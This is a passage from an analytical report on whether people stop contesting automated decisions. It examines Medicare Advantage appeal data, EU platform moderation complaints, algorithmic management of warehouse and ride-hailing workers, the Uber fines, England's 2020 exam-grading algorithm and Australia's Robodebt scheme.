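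The rise may reflect a change in the mix of denials rather than a greater willingness among patients to object. At UnitedHealthcare, the largest of these insurers, the denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022, while its overall denial rate barely changed. People appeal denials of this kind of care more often than most. If they appealed 27% of these denials and 7% of all others, an increase in such care from 5% to 15% of denials would raise the overall appeal rate from 8% to 10%, even if patients were no more willing to appeal than before.

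Many appeals also come from doctors' offices and hospitals, and the government's data do not separate these from appeals by patients. Hospital staff who file hundreds of appeals a year learn which ones succeed, and the hospital has money at stake, so they are unlikely to give up after two refusals, as a sick 80-year-old might. Patients could therefore be giving up while the staff who appeal for them grow more persistent, and the total number of appeals would stay about the same.

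The data also don't separate automated denials from human ones. Insurers typically answer a request in about a day, which KFF thinks is probably due at least partly to AI and electronic processing. A bill in Congress would make insurers report how many requests they approve or deny with such technology. For now, we can say only that insurers were automating more of the process during these years and the contest rate held up. That is some evidence against a rapid loss of resistance, but weak evidence about automated decisions in particular.

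### Differences between insurers, and the figures for 2025

In 2024 the share of denials that led to an appeal ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated medical group. Its doctors may rarely request care that the insurer would deny, or they may be reluctant to challenge an organisation they belong to. Kaiser's patients also won their appeals least often, 51% of the time, compared with 95.5% at another insurer, Centene. If they were appealing only their strongest cases, they should have won more often than patients elsewhere. Perhaps more of Kaiser's denials were sound, or perhaps it was less willing to reverse them.

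This range is much wider than any change in the national figure since 2019. Researchers might therefore learn more about why people don't appeal by comparing insurers than by following the national figure over time.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. A new federal rule requires insurers to post these percentages on their websites, but not the number of appeals, so KFF could not calculate the share of denials that people appealed, and the series can't be extended to 2025.

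The drop from 80.7% to 67% may not be a real change either. The 2025 figure covers six large insurers and leaves out urgent requests, and KFF weighted each insurer by its membership rather than by its number of appeals. Suppose two insurers have the same number of members, and one reverses 90% of 90,000 appealed denials while the other reverses 40% of 10,000. Weighting by appeals gives a success rate of 85%, while weighting by membership gives 65%.

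### How many unchallenged denials were wrong

People choose which denials to appeal, so the 80.7% success rate may not hold for the 3.63 million denials that went unchallenged, and we can't conclude that insurers would have reversed 2.9 million of them. A doctor with a strong case and complete records has more reason to appeal than one who half expected the denial. Figures for care after a hospital stay, which KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) takes from two federal reports, are consistent with this.

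| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials that led to an appeal | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% |

Across the three types of care, people won less often where they appealed a larger share of denials. This would make sense if people appeal their strongest cases first, but the types of care also differ in other ways. The pattern did not hold in traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative. In 2022, people there appealed 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and 6.6% of denials for certain outpatient services, and won about a quarter of appeals in each category.

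An appeal can overturn a denial that was correct when the insurer made it, for example if the original request lacked a document. The health policy scholar Miranda Yaver, whom Connole quotes, would require insurers to explain each reversal, because some result from billing-code errors or a change in the patient's condition.

Insurers may also reverse denials for tactical reasons. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds on appeal goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the plan's public quality rating. If few people appeal, it can be cheaper to deny many requests and reverse the denials that are appealed. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, handled half of all requests for nursing facilities. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal, according to *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*,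 a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). This tactic could explain the high reversal rate, but it could equally be that naviHealth wrongly denied a great deal of care.

A random sample of denials is a better starting point than appeal records because it does not depend on who appealed. The American Physical Therapy Association (APTA, 2022) reported that the inspector general had experts review 250 prior authorization denials from 2019, chosen at random from 15 large insurers, and that they found 13% to be wrong. The sample is small, so the true figure could easily be between 9% and 17%. The reviewers traced errors to both manual and computerised checks.

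The 13% covers both appealed and unappealed denials. Applied to 2024, it implies 533,000 wrong denials. If each of the 380,500 reversals corrected one of these, only 152,500 wrong denials went unchallenged, or about 4% of all unchallenged denials. If many reversals had other causes, more wrong denials would have gone unchallenged.

| Assumption about the 3.63 million unchallenged denials | Number wrong or reversible |
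|---|---|
| They resemble the denials that people appealed (80.7%) | 2.93 million |
| They are half as likely to succeed (40%) | 1.45 million |
| 13% are wrong, as in the expert review | 472,000 |
| 13% of all denials are wrong, and appeals caught as many as they could | 152,500 |

The highest estimate is 19 times the lowest, so the records cannot show whether patients who don't appeal because they expect to lose are right. To find out, an insurer or regulator could reopen a random sample of unchallenged denials and review each one as if the patient had appealed.

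Appeal records could also become less informative if insurers learn to predict who will object. Internal documents show that in late 2022 and early 2023 UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed, so that staff could handle those cases earlier. If an insurer takes more care only in those cases, appeals and reversals will fall, but patients who were never going to appeal will be wrongly denied as often as before.

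### Complaints to platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users complain to a platform for free about decisions to remove their posts or suspend their accounts. Most of these decisions are automated. Between late April and September 2023, Facebook removed 46.7 million posts and other items in Europe, 94% of them automatically, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2023). Users made 1.75 million complaints, and Facebook restored the content in 33% of those cases.

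That is 3.7 complaints for every 100 removals, but the rate varied widely by type of content. Spam made up 20 million of the removals and drew fewer than one complaint per 100, while hate speech drew about 16. Facebook also removed 103.5 million accounts, pages and groups. These removals drew 13.2 million complaints, or 13 per 100, and only 13% of the complaints succeeded.

If a platform gets better at catching spam, its overall contest rate will fall even if users behave as before. Comparing removals of the same kind is safer, and Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2024) has the figures to do this for the next six months.

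| Reason for removal | Complaints per 100 removals, April–September 2023 | Complaints per 100 removals, October 2023–March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying and harassment | 25.6 | 26.0 |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 10.9 | 10.4 |
| Child nudity and physical abuse | 10.4 | 12.4 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.2 | 20.9 |
| Hate organisations | 11.7 | 8.2 |
| Terrorism | 5.3 | 17.1 |

Complaints became more common in four of the six categories, while the automated share of all removals rose from 94% to 97%. The ratios are approximate because some complaints concern earlier removals and the two reports cover slightly different territories. A year is also too short to reveal slow adaptation. The large increases for terrorism and child exploitation suggest a change in what Facebook was removing, since users are unlikely to have become three times as willing to contest one rule and less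 willing to contest another.

Later figures come from different platforms and do not form a series. TikTok removed about 27.8 million items in the first half of 2025 (TikTok, 2025, *Digital Services Act*). A year later, the six-month figure was about 104 million, with 94.1% removed without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). In between, TikTok had begun to count deleted comments. That change alone would make the contest rate, measured as complaints divided by removals, fall sharply.

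The totals for all large platforms do not suggest that users have stopped complaining. Users have appealed 165 million moderation decisions to the platforms since the DSA began to apply, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates from the platforms' reports that the largest services decided 45.3 million complaints in the second half of 2025 alone and reversed the original decision in 39.1% of them. The two rates are not comparable because Maynard's total includes online shops, some of which reverse over 90% of contested decisions. Platforms first published reports in a common format in February 2026 (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026), so there is little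 consistent data over time yet.

On platforms, as in health insurance, the success rate of appeals is a misleading guide to unchallenged decisions. TikTok reversed its decision in 46.2% of the complaints it decided in the second half of 2025. But when it checked its automated removals from the same period, it confirmed 97.6% of them as correct, according to Global Dating Insights. TikTok made both assessments itself, but both figures can be accurate if people complain mainly when the platform has made a mistake.

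Complaining can also carry a penalty. The DSA lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly file unfounded complaints, and Maynard counts 1.65 million such suspensions in six months, 1.5 million of them at YouTube. YouTube reversed its decision in only 9.6% of complaints. Its users might stop complaining because they expect to lose or because they fear a suspension, and neither would mean they had accepted its decisions.

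### Disputes outside the platform

Users who are still dissatisfied can go to an independent dispute body, usually for free, but very few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 1,800 complaints that users had lost.

However, the number is growing quickly. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, received 177 eligible disputes in April 2025 and 1,595 in March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Part of the growth came from new types of cases, since the centre began accepting disputes about Instagram in May 2025 and about suspended accounts in June. User groups also submitted many cases in March. Still, suspended accounts became the centre's largest category almost as soon as it accepted them, with more than 14,000 requests by March 2026. This surge suggests that many people had not challenged decisions earlier because they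 had nowhere to take their complaints.

The centre decided 72% of its roughly 10,300 cases in the user's favour by default, because the platform did not send the disputed content within 30 days of being asked. When the centre did see the content, it ruled against the platform 59% of the time. Adding the default decisions raises the figure to 88%, and such decisions probably also explain much of the 85.5% that Maynard reports for all dispute bodies together. For suspended accounts, the centre received enough material to review fewer than 150 of more than 5,000 eligible cases, and it sided with the user in about a third of those it could review.

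These rulings do not bind the platforms. Eder, Russo and colleagues examined the results of another body, User Rights, in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. People who disputed a decision by TikTok got what they wanted in 69% of cases, compared with less than 7% for Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in stronger enforcement, but the gap between two companies under the same law is too large to dismiss for that reason.

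A Facebook user who wins by default and still can't open her account learns from experience that appealing is useless. Appeals Centre Europe hears from frustrated users every week. If its caseload shrinks while platforms continue to ignore its rulings, resignation would be a more likely explanation than satisfaction. Gaventa's account of defeat in the Appalachian valley predicts such a decline, and the centre's monthly figures would be a good place to look for it.

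### Appeals written with AI

Appeals in Medicare Advantage had not surged by 2024, two years after the release of ChatGPT, even though AI can draft an appeal in seconds. The contest rate was 11% in 2021 and 11.5% in 2024. The 2025 figures that insurers posted omit the number of appeals, so they cannot be used to tell whether this has changed. Neither KFF's series nor the platforms' totals separate out appeals written by chatbots, so any effect on volume has to be inferred from the timing.

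A well-written appeal is of little use if the operator provides no way to submit it, and AI saves the user almost no effort if the form offers only a button. The European Commission has reached the preliminary view that Meta's appeals process makes it hard for users to explain why they disagree or to submit supporting evidence, as the law firm Slaughter and May reports in *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. Where platforms suspend people for unfounded complaints, someone who lets a chatbot contest every decision could also lose the right to contest an important one.

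If AI does increase the number of appeals, the results could help show how many unchallenged denials are wrong. Suppose appeals in Medicare Advantage doubled from 471,500 to 943,000 and reversals rose from 380,500 to 569,000. The additional appeals would have succeeded 40% of the time, which would mean that many people had been giving up on care they could have had. The overall success rate would still fall from 81% to 60%, which might be misread as a sign that the new appeals were nearly all weak.

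The success rate could also fall because insurers had started to reject appeals automatically. This can be checked in Medicare Advantage, where every denial that an insurer upholds goes to the independent reviewer. The reviewer should overrule the insurer more often if the insurer has stopped reading appeals, but about as often as before if the new appeals are simply weak. Article 20 of the DSA forbids platforms to decide complaints by automated means alone, but rejected complaints do not automatically go to an outside reviewer, so a user who suspects that no human read her complaint has to take it further herself.

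## Workers managed by algorithms

Most people only occasionally receive an insurance denial or have a post removed. Warehouse workers and ride-hailing drivers deal with the same software all day, often for years, and can lose pay or their jobs because of a bad decision. If repeated exposure makes people stop contesting automated decisions, these workers should be among the first to stop. But their complaints could also fall while they remain just as willing to object, because employers can punish workers who complain, unhappy workers can quit, and those who stay for years have time to find the system's weak spots.

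### What the software does

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, pay, rate, discipline or dismiss workers. The OECD includes software that only partly automates a manager's tasks, according to MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026), so the term also covers workplaces that still have human managers.

Ride-hailing companies have automated most of a manager's job. Cameron (2022), in *"Making Out" While Driving*, describes how the software matches drivers with passengers within seconds, gives directions block by block and changes fares with demand. A driver might get a pop-up message saying that ten more minutes of work would bring the day's earnings up to yesterday's. Passengers' ratings and the driver's record of accepting and cancelling rides replace the performance review. The company warns in its guidelines that it may close a driver's account over complaints,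 a low rating or a departure from the app's route, but it doesn't specify the minimum rating.

In Amazon's warehouses, scanners record the time between barcode scans, and software turns this into an hourly rate. In *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025), workers said that new pickers, who fetch items from the shelves, must collect about 200 items an hour and that the peak-season target is 420. A few minutes without a scan count as "time off task", and one worker said that more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal.

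In *Algorithmic Management*, Wood distinguishes three levels of automation. In "conditional" algorithmic management, human managers step in when the system prompts them. In "high" algorithmic management, the system runs without them, and in "full" algorithmic management, they cannot intervene at all. The level of automation affects how workers can object. An Amazon worker whose scanner wrongly records her as idle can explain what happened to her manager, who can correct the record, but a driver whose account closes automatically has nobody to talk to.

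Amazon workers frequently contest automated records in short conversations that appeal statistics don't include. The outcome depends heavily on the manager. One worker, after the system logged an hour of her work as a break, said she was lucky to be on good terms with management. Another said that managers sometimes believed an explanation and sometimes gave a warning anyway.

### Games on the shop floor

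The sociologist Michael Burawoy worked as a machine operator in an American factory in the 1970s and wanted to know why he and his colleagues worked so hard. The factory paid a bonus for output above a quota, and the operators treated reaching it as a game they called "making out". Easy jobs, known as "gravy", let them slow down or build up a reserve, while hard jobs were "stinkers". Winning brought status as well as money, and a colleague who came over to talk usually asked first whether you were making out.

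Burawoy concluded in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) that neither coercion nor the bonus could explain his devotion to the game. Winning relieved the boredom and made him feel skilled. But people who play a game accept its rules while they play. An operator working out how to beat the rate on a machine isn't asking who sets the rates, and the company gets more output. In a later essay that Cheon and Erickson quote, Burawoy wrote that "consent rather than fear ruled the shop floor".

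He saw this as a historical change. Nineteenth-century factories had relied on close supervision, strict discipline and the threat of unemployment, according to *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (2026). As workers fought back, employers developed subtler methods and kept coercion in the background.

Consent of this kind differs from both rationalization and resignation. An operator can think the rates are a swindle and be confident he can beat them, yet never dispute them because he is busy trying to. A survey would find plenty of discontent and no despair, but the company would receive few complaints.

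Burawoy based his theory partly on his own absorption in the game, but he was a researcher who could leave whenever he liked. Operators with families to support may have cared more about the bonus than he did. Cameron notes that workers stop playing such games when the outcome becomes too random or too predictable. After Uber introduced dynamic pricing in the UK, drivers could no longer tell how Uber set their pay. If games had been keeping them from objecting, as Burawoy's theory implies, they should have become more likely to object.

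### Tricks in Amazon's warehouses

Cheon and Erickson's study lasted two years. Cheon read three online forums run by Amazon warehouse workers, for two or three hours a week at first and for at least 20 hours a week in two later periods. She also interviewed 16 workers from 16 warehouses in 12 US states, who had been in the job for six months to five years. She had no access to the warehouses. Many workers refused to talk to her, some because they suspected she worked for Amazon and others because they had signed non-disclosure agreements or were too tired.

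Workers described many ways to improve their figures, which they called tricks:

- A picker with a slow route logs out for five minutes. The software gives the route to someone else, and the picker logs back in and usually gets a better one.
- A worker with a mobile printer prints the barcodes for a batch of items and their shelves, then scans them all in one place.
- A worker shelving ten copies of a book scans the same copy ten times and puts them all away together.
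- A worker scans an item for a friend who has gone to the toilet, so that the friend's record shows no gap.

Cheon and Erickson see most of these tricks as both consent and resistance, because the workers deceive the software in order to meet the company's target. The researchers put secretly sitting down to rest in a second category, because it breaks a rule without disputing it. Only a few workers refused to take part at all, for example by clocking in from home with a false GPS location.

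Tricks like the first can also set workers against each other, because a colleague gets the slow route. Tricks may even help keep an unreasonable target in place. Suppose the target is 300 items an hour and honest work produces 270. If everyone uses tricks to record 310, managers will see a workforce that meets the target, and a worker who says it is too high will have no figures to support her.

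Cheon and Erickson found little collective action. They suggest that tracking each person's output may encourage people to play alone, and that Amazon monitors and thwarts attempts to organise. The work also leaves little time to talk, so workers learn about the system mostly online. Isolation and fear of retaliation could explain the lack of protest even if nobody had adapted. The interviewees were active on forums where workers swap tips, so tricks may be less common among other workers.

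The study can't show whether contesting had declined, because it did not track individuals from their first months in the job. One experienced picker said she had heard of many tricks over the years, which is consistent with people learning them gradually. But she might have complained just as little when she was new.

### The same drivers, two years later

Cameron followed individual drivers in a four-year study that included 160 hours of work as a driver, 112 rides as a passenger, and interviews with 63 drivers in 23 North American cities. Cameron interviewed 44 of the drivers again 18 to 24 months later and 36 in a third round, which covered the pandemic. All but one of the 63 drove to pay for household essentials.

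The drivers played two games. In the relational game, they tried to give passengers a good ride and used the app's ratings to keep score. One carried water, blankets and three phone chargers, and was delighted when two passengers called him the best driver ever for giving them food. These drivers also tended to follow the app's other suggestions and see the software as working on their behalf. In the efficiency game, drivers tried to earn as much as possible for their time. They did nothing extra for passengers, kept their own records because the app's were inadequate, and sometimes manipulated the software. They saw the company as an adversary.

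Both groups worked hard, so it is hard to tell from effort alone what a driver thinks of the company. Relational players may keep quiet because they are satisfied, and efficiency players because they prefer to get even. Cameron also expects the two attitudes to affect how long drivers stay. If the adversarial drivers leave sooner, the remaining workforce will look more contented each year even if no driver's opinion changes, as expected from Hirschman's argument about exit.

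The repeated interviews have the same problem, because 27 of the 63 drivers were missing by the third round and they may have been the unhappiest. Cameron was also studying how drivers find meaning in the work, and did not count how often each person disputed a decision. Interviewing the same drivers repeatedly is the right kind of design for testing adaptation, but the study would also need a record of every suspension or pay dispute and what the driver did about it.

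In a 2024 article based on seven years of research, Cameron argued that ride-hailing drivers come to consent to the software's control both by following it and by manipulating it. The app offers frequent, narrow choices, such as whether to take the next ride, and making these choices helps drivers feel skilful and in control. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling?*, Cameron describes drivers who move to busier areas or decline several rides in a row to push up fares. These tactics keep drivers online, which is one of the company's main aims. Many of the drivers said they liked the work, and Cameron calls it a "good bad job" because the sense of choice can hide its deeper problems.

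A driver who likes choosing among rides may still object to a suspension. A suspension removes those choices, so it should also end the consent they produce. None of this research compared how relational and efficiency players react when the company blocks their account.

### When beating the system replaces challenging it

For an individual worker, a trick often makes more sense than a complaint. Suppose a pay rule costs a driver €1,000 a year. A complaint would take €60 worth of his time and has a 1% chance of changing the rule, so the expected gain of €10 isn't worth the time. If declining short trips recovers €500 a year at no cost, he will do that instead.

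A thousand drivers in his position would together gain €1 million a year from a better rule, or €1,000 each. If each contributes €60 to a legal challenge with a 10% chance of success, each can expect a return of €100 from the first year alone. But if they all already recover €500 a year through tricks, winning would gain each driver only another €500, and the expected first-year return falls to €50, less than the contribution. Tricks can therefore weaken the case for a collective challenge that would otherwise be worthwhile, even though the drivers still lose €500 a year and dislike the rule as much as ever.

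Tricks might also have the opposite effect. Workers have to learn how a system works to beat it, and they could use that knowledge in a complaint. Amazon workers use the same forums to exchange tricks and to discuss errors and unfair targets. Scott would regard the tricks themselves as resistance, and they do take some control away from the company. But the rule still applies to everyone who doesn't know the tricks.

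Researchers can test whether workers' tricks replace complaints or support them by looking at what happens when a company closes a loophole. If tricks replace complaints, then complaints, union membership or resignations should rise soon after a popular trick stops working. If tricks support complaints, closing the loophole should make little difference or even reduce complaints, because workers would have less reason to share what they know with each other.

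### Strikes, slowdowns and workers' own data

In a 2020 review, the management scholars Kellogg, Valentine and Christin coined the word "algoactivism" for workers' individual and collective resistance to algorithmic control. The broad term is useful for describing what workers do, but it can hide a decline in contesting. If strikes became rare while tricks became common, the total amount of algoactivism could stay the same.

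Some collective resistance falls between the two. Drivers can log off together so that the software registers a shortage and raises fares. This takes trust and planning, but it exploits the pricing rule rather than trying to change it. Cheon and Erickson cite a study in which a small group of workers developed enough shared understanding to coordinate slowdowns. They also describe YouTube creators who jointly demanded answers on social media about an algorithm that decides which videos earn money. The creators were challenging the system itself, and they had an audience that a warehouse worker lacks.

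Amazon workers in Germany have gone on strike, so the lack of collective action in Cheon and Erickson's American study is not an inevitable result of being managed by software. Workers in both countries have scanners and hourly rates, but unions and labour law protect those in Germany more. If exposure to the software were enough to wear down resistance, these protections should matter less.

Ride-hailing drivers find it difficult to meet each other. Most of Cameron's participants did not know another driver, and one said he saw others only as icons on the passenger app. Taxi drivers used to meet in garages and airport queues. A driver who knows no other drivers can't easily find out that a problem is common, which is one reason projects that pool workers' data matter. Researchers have built tools that let workers combine their records and audit an employer's algorithm, and Worker Info Exchange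 did this for the Uber drivers in the Oxford audit. A driver can learn from a shared dataset that a loss he had put down to bad luck also happened to hundreds of others.

### The Uber case, from complaint to fine

The Ligue des droits de l'Homme brought a complaint for 171 Uber drivers that led to three fines. The CNIL gives the dates of the fines, and Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million* gives the date the investigation started.

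| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | Uber's software suspends drivers in Europe without human involvement |
| 2020 | The Ligue des droits de l'Homme complains to the CNIL, and adds to the complaint in 2021 |
| April 2021 | The Dutch authority begins its investigation |
| December 2023 | It fines Uber €10 million for failing to inform drivers properly |
| July 2024 | It fines Uber €290 million for sending drivers' data outside the EU |
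| August 2026 | It fines Uber €824,990,000 for unlawful automated decisions |

Besides detours, the software flagged trips that drivers accepted but apparently did not intend to complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*). Uber says the resulting suspensions were usually brief and that a human reviewed any permanent account closure for fraud. The regulator found that software alone had permanently removed some drivers with low ratings, which Uber disputes. The regulator also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions, so some may not have known they had grounds for a complaint.

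The main decision came about six years after the complaint and eight years after the earliest incidents. Uber has appealed, and Sterling notes that companies often get such fines reduced or overturned after years in court. The fine is a penalty, so it does not repay any driver's lost earnings. PersonalData.io, which had helped the drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation.

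A worker who expects to leave within two or three years has little to gain from a case that takes six, however strongly he objects. A driver suspended for a few days in 2019 needed his account back that week, and by 2026 he might have had a different job. When Cameron first interviewed the 63 American drivers, they had been in the industry for an average of 14 months.

The challenge led Uber to stop the practice, and the company says its policies now include human review and let drivers contest suspensions (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights*). These changes can help drivers who never complained. This is a typical problem with contesting decisions, because the people who make the effort get only a small part of the benefit. An association can take on a case like this because it does not need a quick return and will still exist when the ruling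 arrives.

The case also shows that some drivers were willing to object while the software was still suspending people. But nobody has published how many drivers the Ligue or PersonalData.io approached, or how many declined to join. Without those figures, the 171 complaints don't show how common this willingness was, or whether drivers became less willing to object after several suspensions.

### New rights, mostly not yet in force

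The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, should make it easier for platform workers to contest decisions without waiting for a regulator. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) reports that the directive gives workers the right to information about automated systems, to human review of significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. The directive also bans platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state, and makes it easier for people who are self-employed only on paper to claim employee status.

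Its protections go further than Article 22 of the GDPR, because they also cover software that merely supports a human decision. A human must take any decision to suspend or close an account, and the platform must explain it in writing. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply, which is much shorter than six years but still a long time for a driver who needs to work.

EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Germany had not published a draft law by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany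 advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026). A directive generally binds private companies only through national law, so most of the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through platforms cannot yet rely on the new rights.

Union campaigns are also a form of contesting, and a count of individual appeals would miss them. Simits (2026) reports in *Delivery workers demand stronger protections as Greece prepares to adopt EU platform* that fourteen Greek delivery workers' unions sent the labour ministry's legislative committee a memorandum in October asking for stronger protection. Unions elsewhere warn that governments plan to weaken existing labour law when they adopt the EU directive, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*.

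The new rights will help only workers who know about them and dare to use them. A reviewer who approves every suspension would technically comply with the law, and a driver who lost two reviews might reasonably not ask for a third. Platforms would therefore need to publish how many decisions they make, how many reviews workers request and how many decisions change as a result.

The missed deadline creates an opportunity for research. Latvia, which lies between Estonia and Lithuania, did not adopt the directive in time. Researchers could follow drivers for the same app in all three countries and record each suspension and each challenge. If challenges rise in Estonia and Lithuania once the rights apply, but not in Latvia, many drivers had been silent because they had no usable way to challenge a suspension. If drivers in Estonia and Lithuania know about the new right and still don't use it,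 the researchers could ask whether they fear retaliation, expect to lose or think the suspensions are fair. Following the same drivers through later suspensions would show whether those who asked for a review the first time still do so the third time, and whether winning affects this.

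## Government systems that were challenged quickly or late

The Uber drivers' complaint took about six years to produce a fine for automated suspensions. Governments have withdrawn some automated systems within days and kept others for years. Exposure to automated decisions might explain the slow cases, if victims objected at first and then gave up. Five well-documented cases allow a rough check of this explanation.

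### England's exam grades

After schools closed in March 2020, the UK's governments cancelled that summer's exams. Teachers in England submitted the grade they expected each student to get and ranked the students in each subject. An algorithm designed by the exam regulator, Ofqual, then adjusted the grades, partly to match each school's past results. In the A-level results students received on 13 August, the algorithm had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' grades, or some 280,000 entries, according to AOL's *Timeline* (2020). Research Professional News (2020) reported that most fell by one grade, but 3.3% fell by two and 0.2% by three or more.

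On 15 August the education secretary said there would be "no U-turn", but on 17 August the government reversed its position and gave students the teachers' grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher. By then Scotland had dropped its own adjusted grades, and students had protested in person. In-person protest is fairly unusual among the campaigns that *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Moharana and colleagues, 2024) describes.

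Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, explained the reversal to MPs in the House of Commons Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children's services* (2020). The minister had promised that students could appeal based on their mock exam results. Ofqual expected these appeals to give 85% or 90% of students their teachers' grades anyway, exclude a few who had no suitable mock result, and take so long that some students would lose university places. Giving everyone their teachers' grades therefore seemed the only orderly solution.

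Taylor also gave an example that helps explain the anger. Suppose 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would miss it. The algorithm in effect had to choose those 200 without an exam, and all 1,000 could reasonably think of themselves as A-grade students. An exam would have disappointed just as many students, but they could have blamed a bad day, while in 2020 they could blame only the authorities.

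Very little of the opposition to the 2020 grading algorithm appears in the appeal records. Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020) counts 1,355 appeals at A level and AS level, covering 3,610 grades. In 1,235 of these appeals, the stated ground was that the school had submitted incorrect data. Only schools and colleges could appeal, and the government had already replaced the algorithm's grades. Appeals changed 1,420 grades, while the government's reversal raised about 280,000.

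The speed of the reversal is also a poor measure of how unfair the system was. Many people believed that the algorithm had penalised poorer students. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) calls this belief a key cause of the anger, but notes that the regulators' own analyses found no widening of the gaps between groups. It criticises the regulators for checking few individual results before publication and relying on appeals to fix mistakes.

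### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, had long checked the earnings declared by people on benefits against tax records. Staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and asked employers for details where necessary. From 2015, a scheme now known as Robodebt replaced most of this work with a calculation that spread the earnings an employer had reported, often for a whole year, evenly over the fortnights in that period. If this average was higher than what the person had declared for a fortnight, the scheme treated the difference as undeclared income.

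Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly declares no income for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight over the full year, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Australian law bases benefits on what people actually earn each fortnight, so averaging was unlawful as well as inaccurate. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), the law professor Terry Carney puts the total at 794,000 unlawful debts against about 526,000 people. He also reports that the department's own data suggested only 7% of its clients had stable earnings.

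People who did not answer the letters usually got a debt. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces much of the official inquiry's account. Recipients had to disprove the figures, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although Centrelink's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people online. Only about 40% of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, but Centrelink still began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. At the pilots' response rate, about 12,000 people a week would not have responded and would have become liable to a debt based on averaged income.

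Some people never had the chance to object. SBS reported that Centrelink sent eight letters to Deanna Amato's old address, and that she learned of her debt only when the government took her A$1,700 tax refund.

Many other people objected early, and by January 2017 newspapers and social media were full of stories about false debts. The inquiry concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Instead, ministers defended it and attacked those who complained. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, found that the scheme complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal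 for Cabinet. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

Individual appeals had little effect on the scheme even when they succeeded. Carney, then a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in March 2017 that the averaging was unlawful, and did so four more times that year. But The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* notes that these hearings were private and the decisions unpublished. Carney says the government lost 220 such cases and never appealed, because an appeal would have made the rulings public. The official in charge of the department's internal reviews admitted never having read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Only about 400 of the unlawful debts, or 0.05%, reached the tribunal.

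It took a public court case to end the scheme, and the government nearly avoided one. In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, challenged a debt of about A$4,000 on behalf of a nurse, Madeleine Masterton. The government cancelled the debt just before the hearing, so the court had nothing to decide. It cancelled Amato's debt too, but that case continued because, by Carney's account, the government would not pay interest on the money it had taken. According to Victoria Legal Aid, the government conceded on 25 November 2019 that the averaging, the 10% penalty and the seizure of the refund were unlawful in Amato's case.

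A government that expects to collect more than a billion dollars can cancel a few debts at little cost. Cancelling a debt also gives the person who complained nearly everything they wanted, so each complaint can succeed while the rule stays in place. Amato's lawyers therefore needed a client who still had something left to claim.

A class action followed, which the parties settled in 2020, and former recipients received about A$112 million in 2022. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025), lawyers reopened the case in 2024 because the inquiry had uncovered evidence they had not seen. The court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, but people who want an individual assessment will not start receiving money until mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

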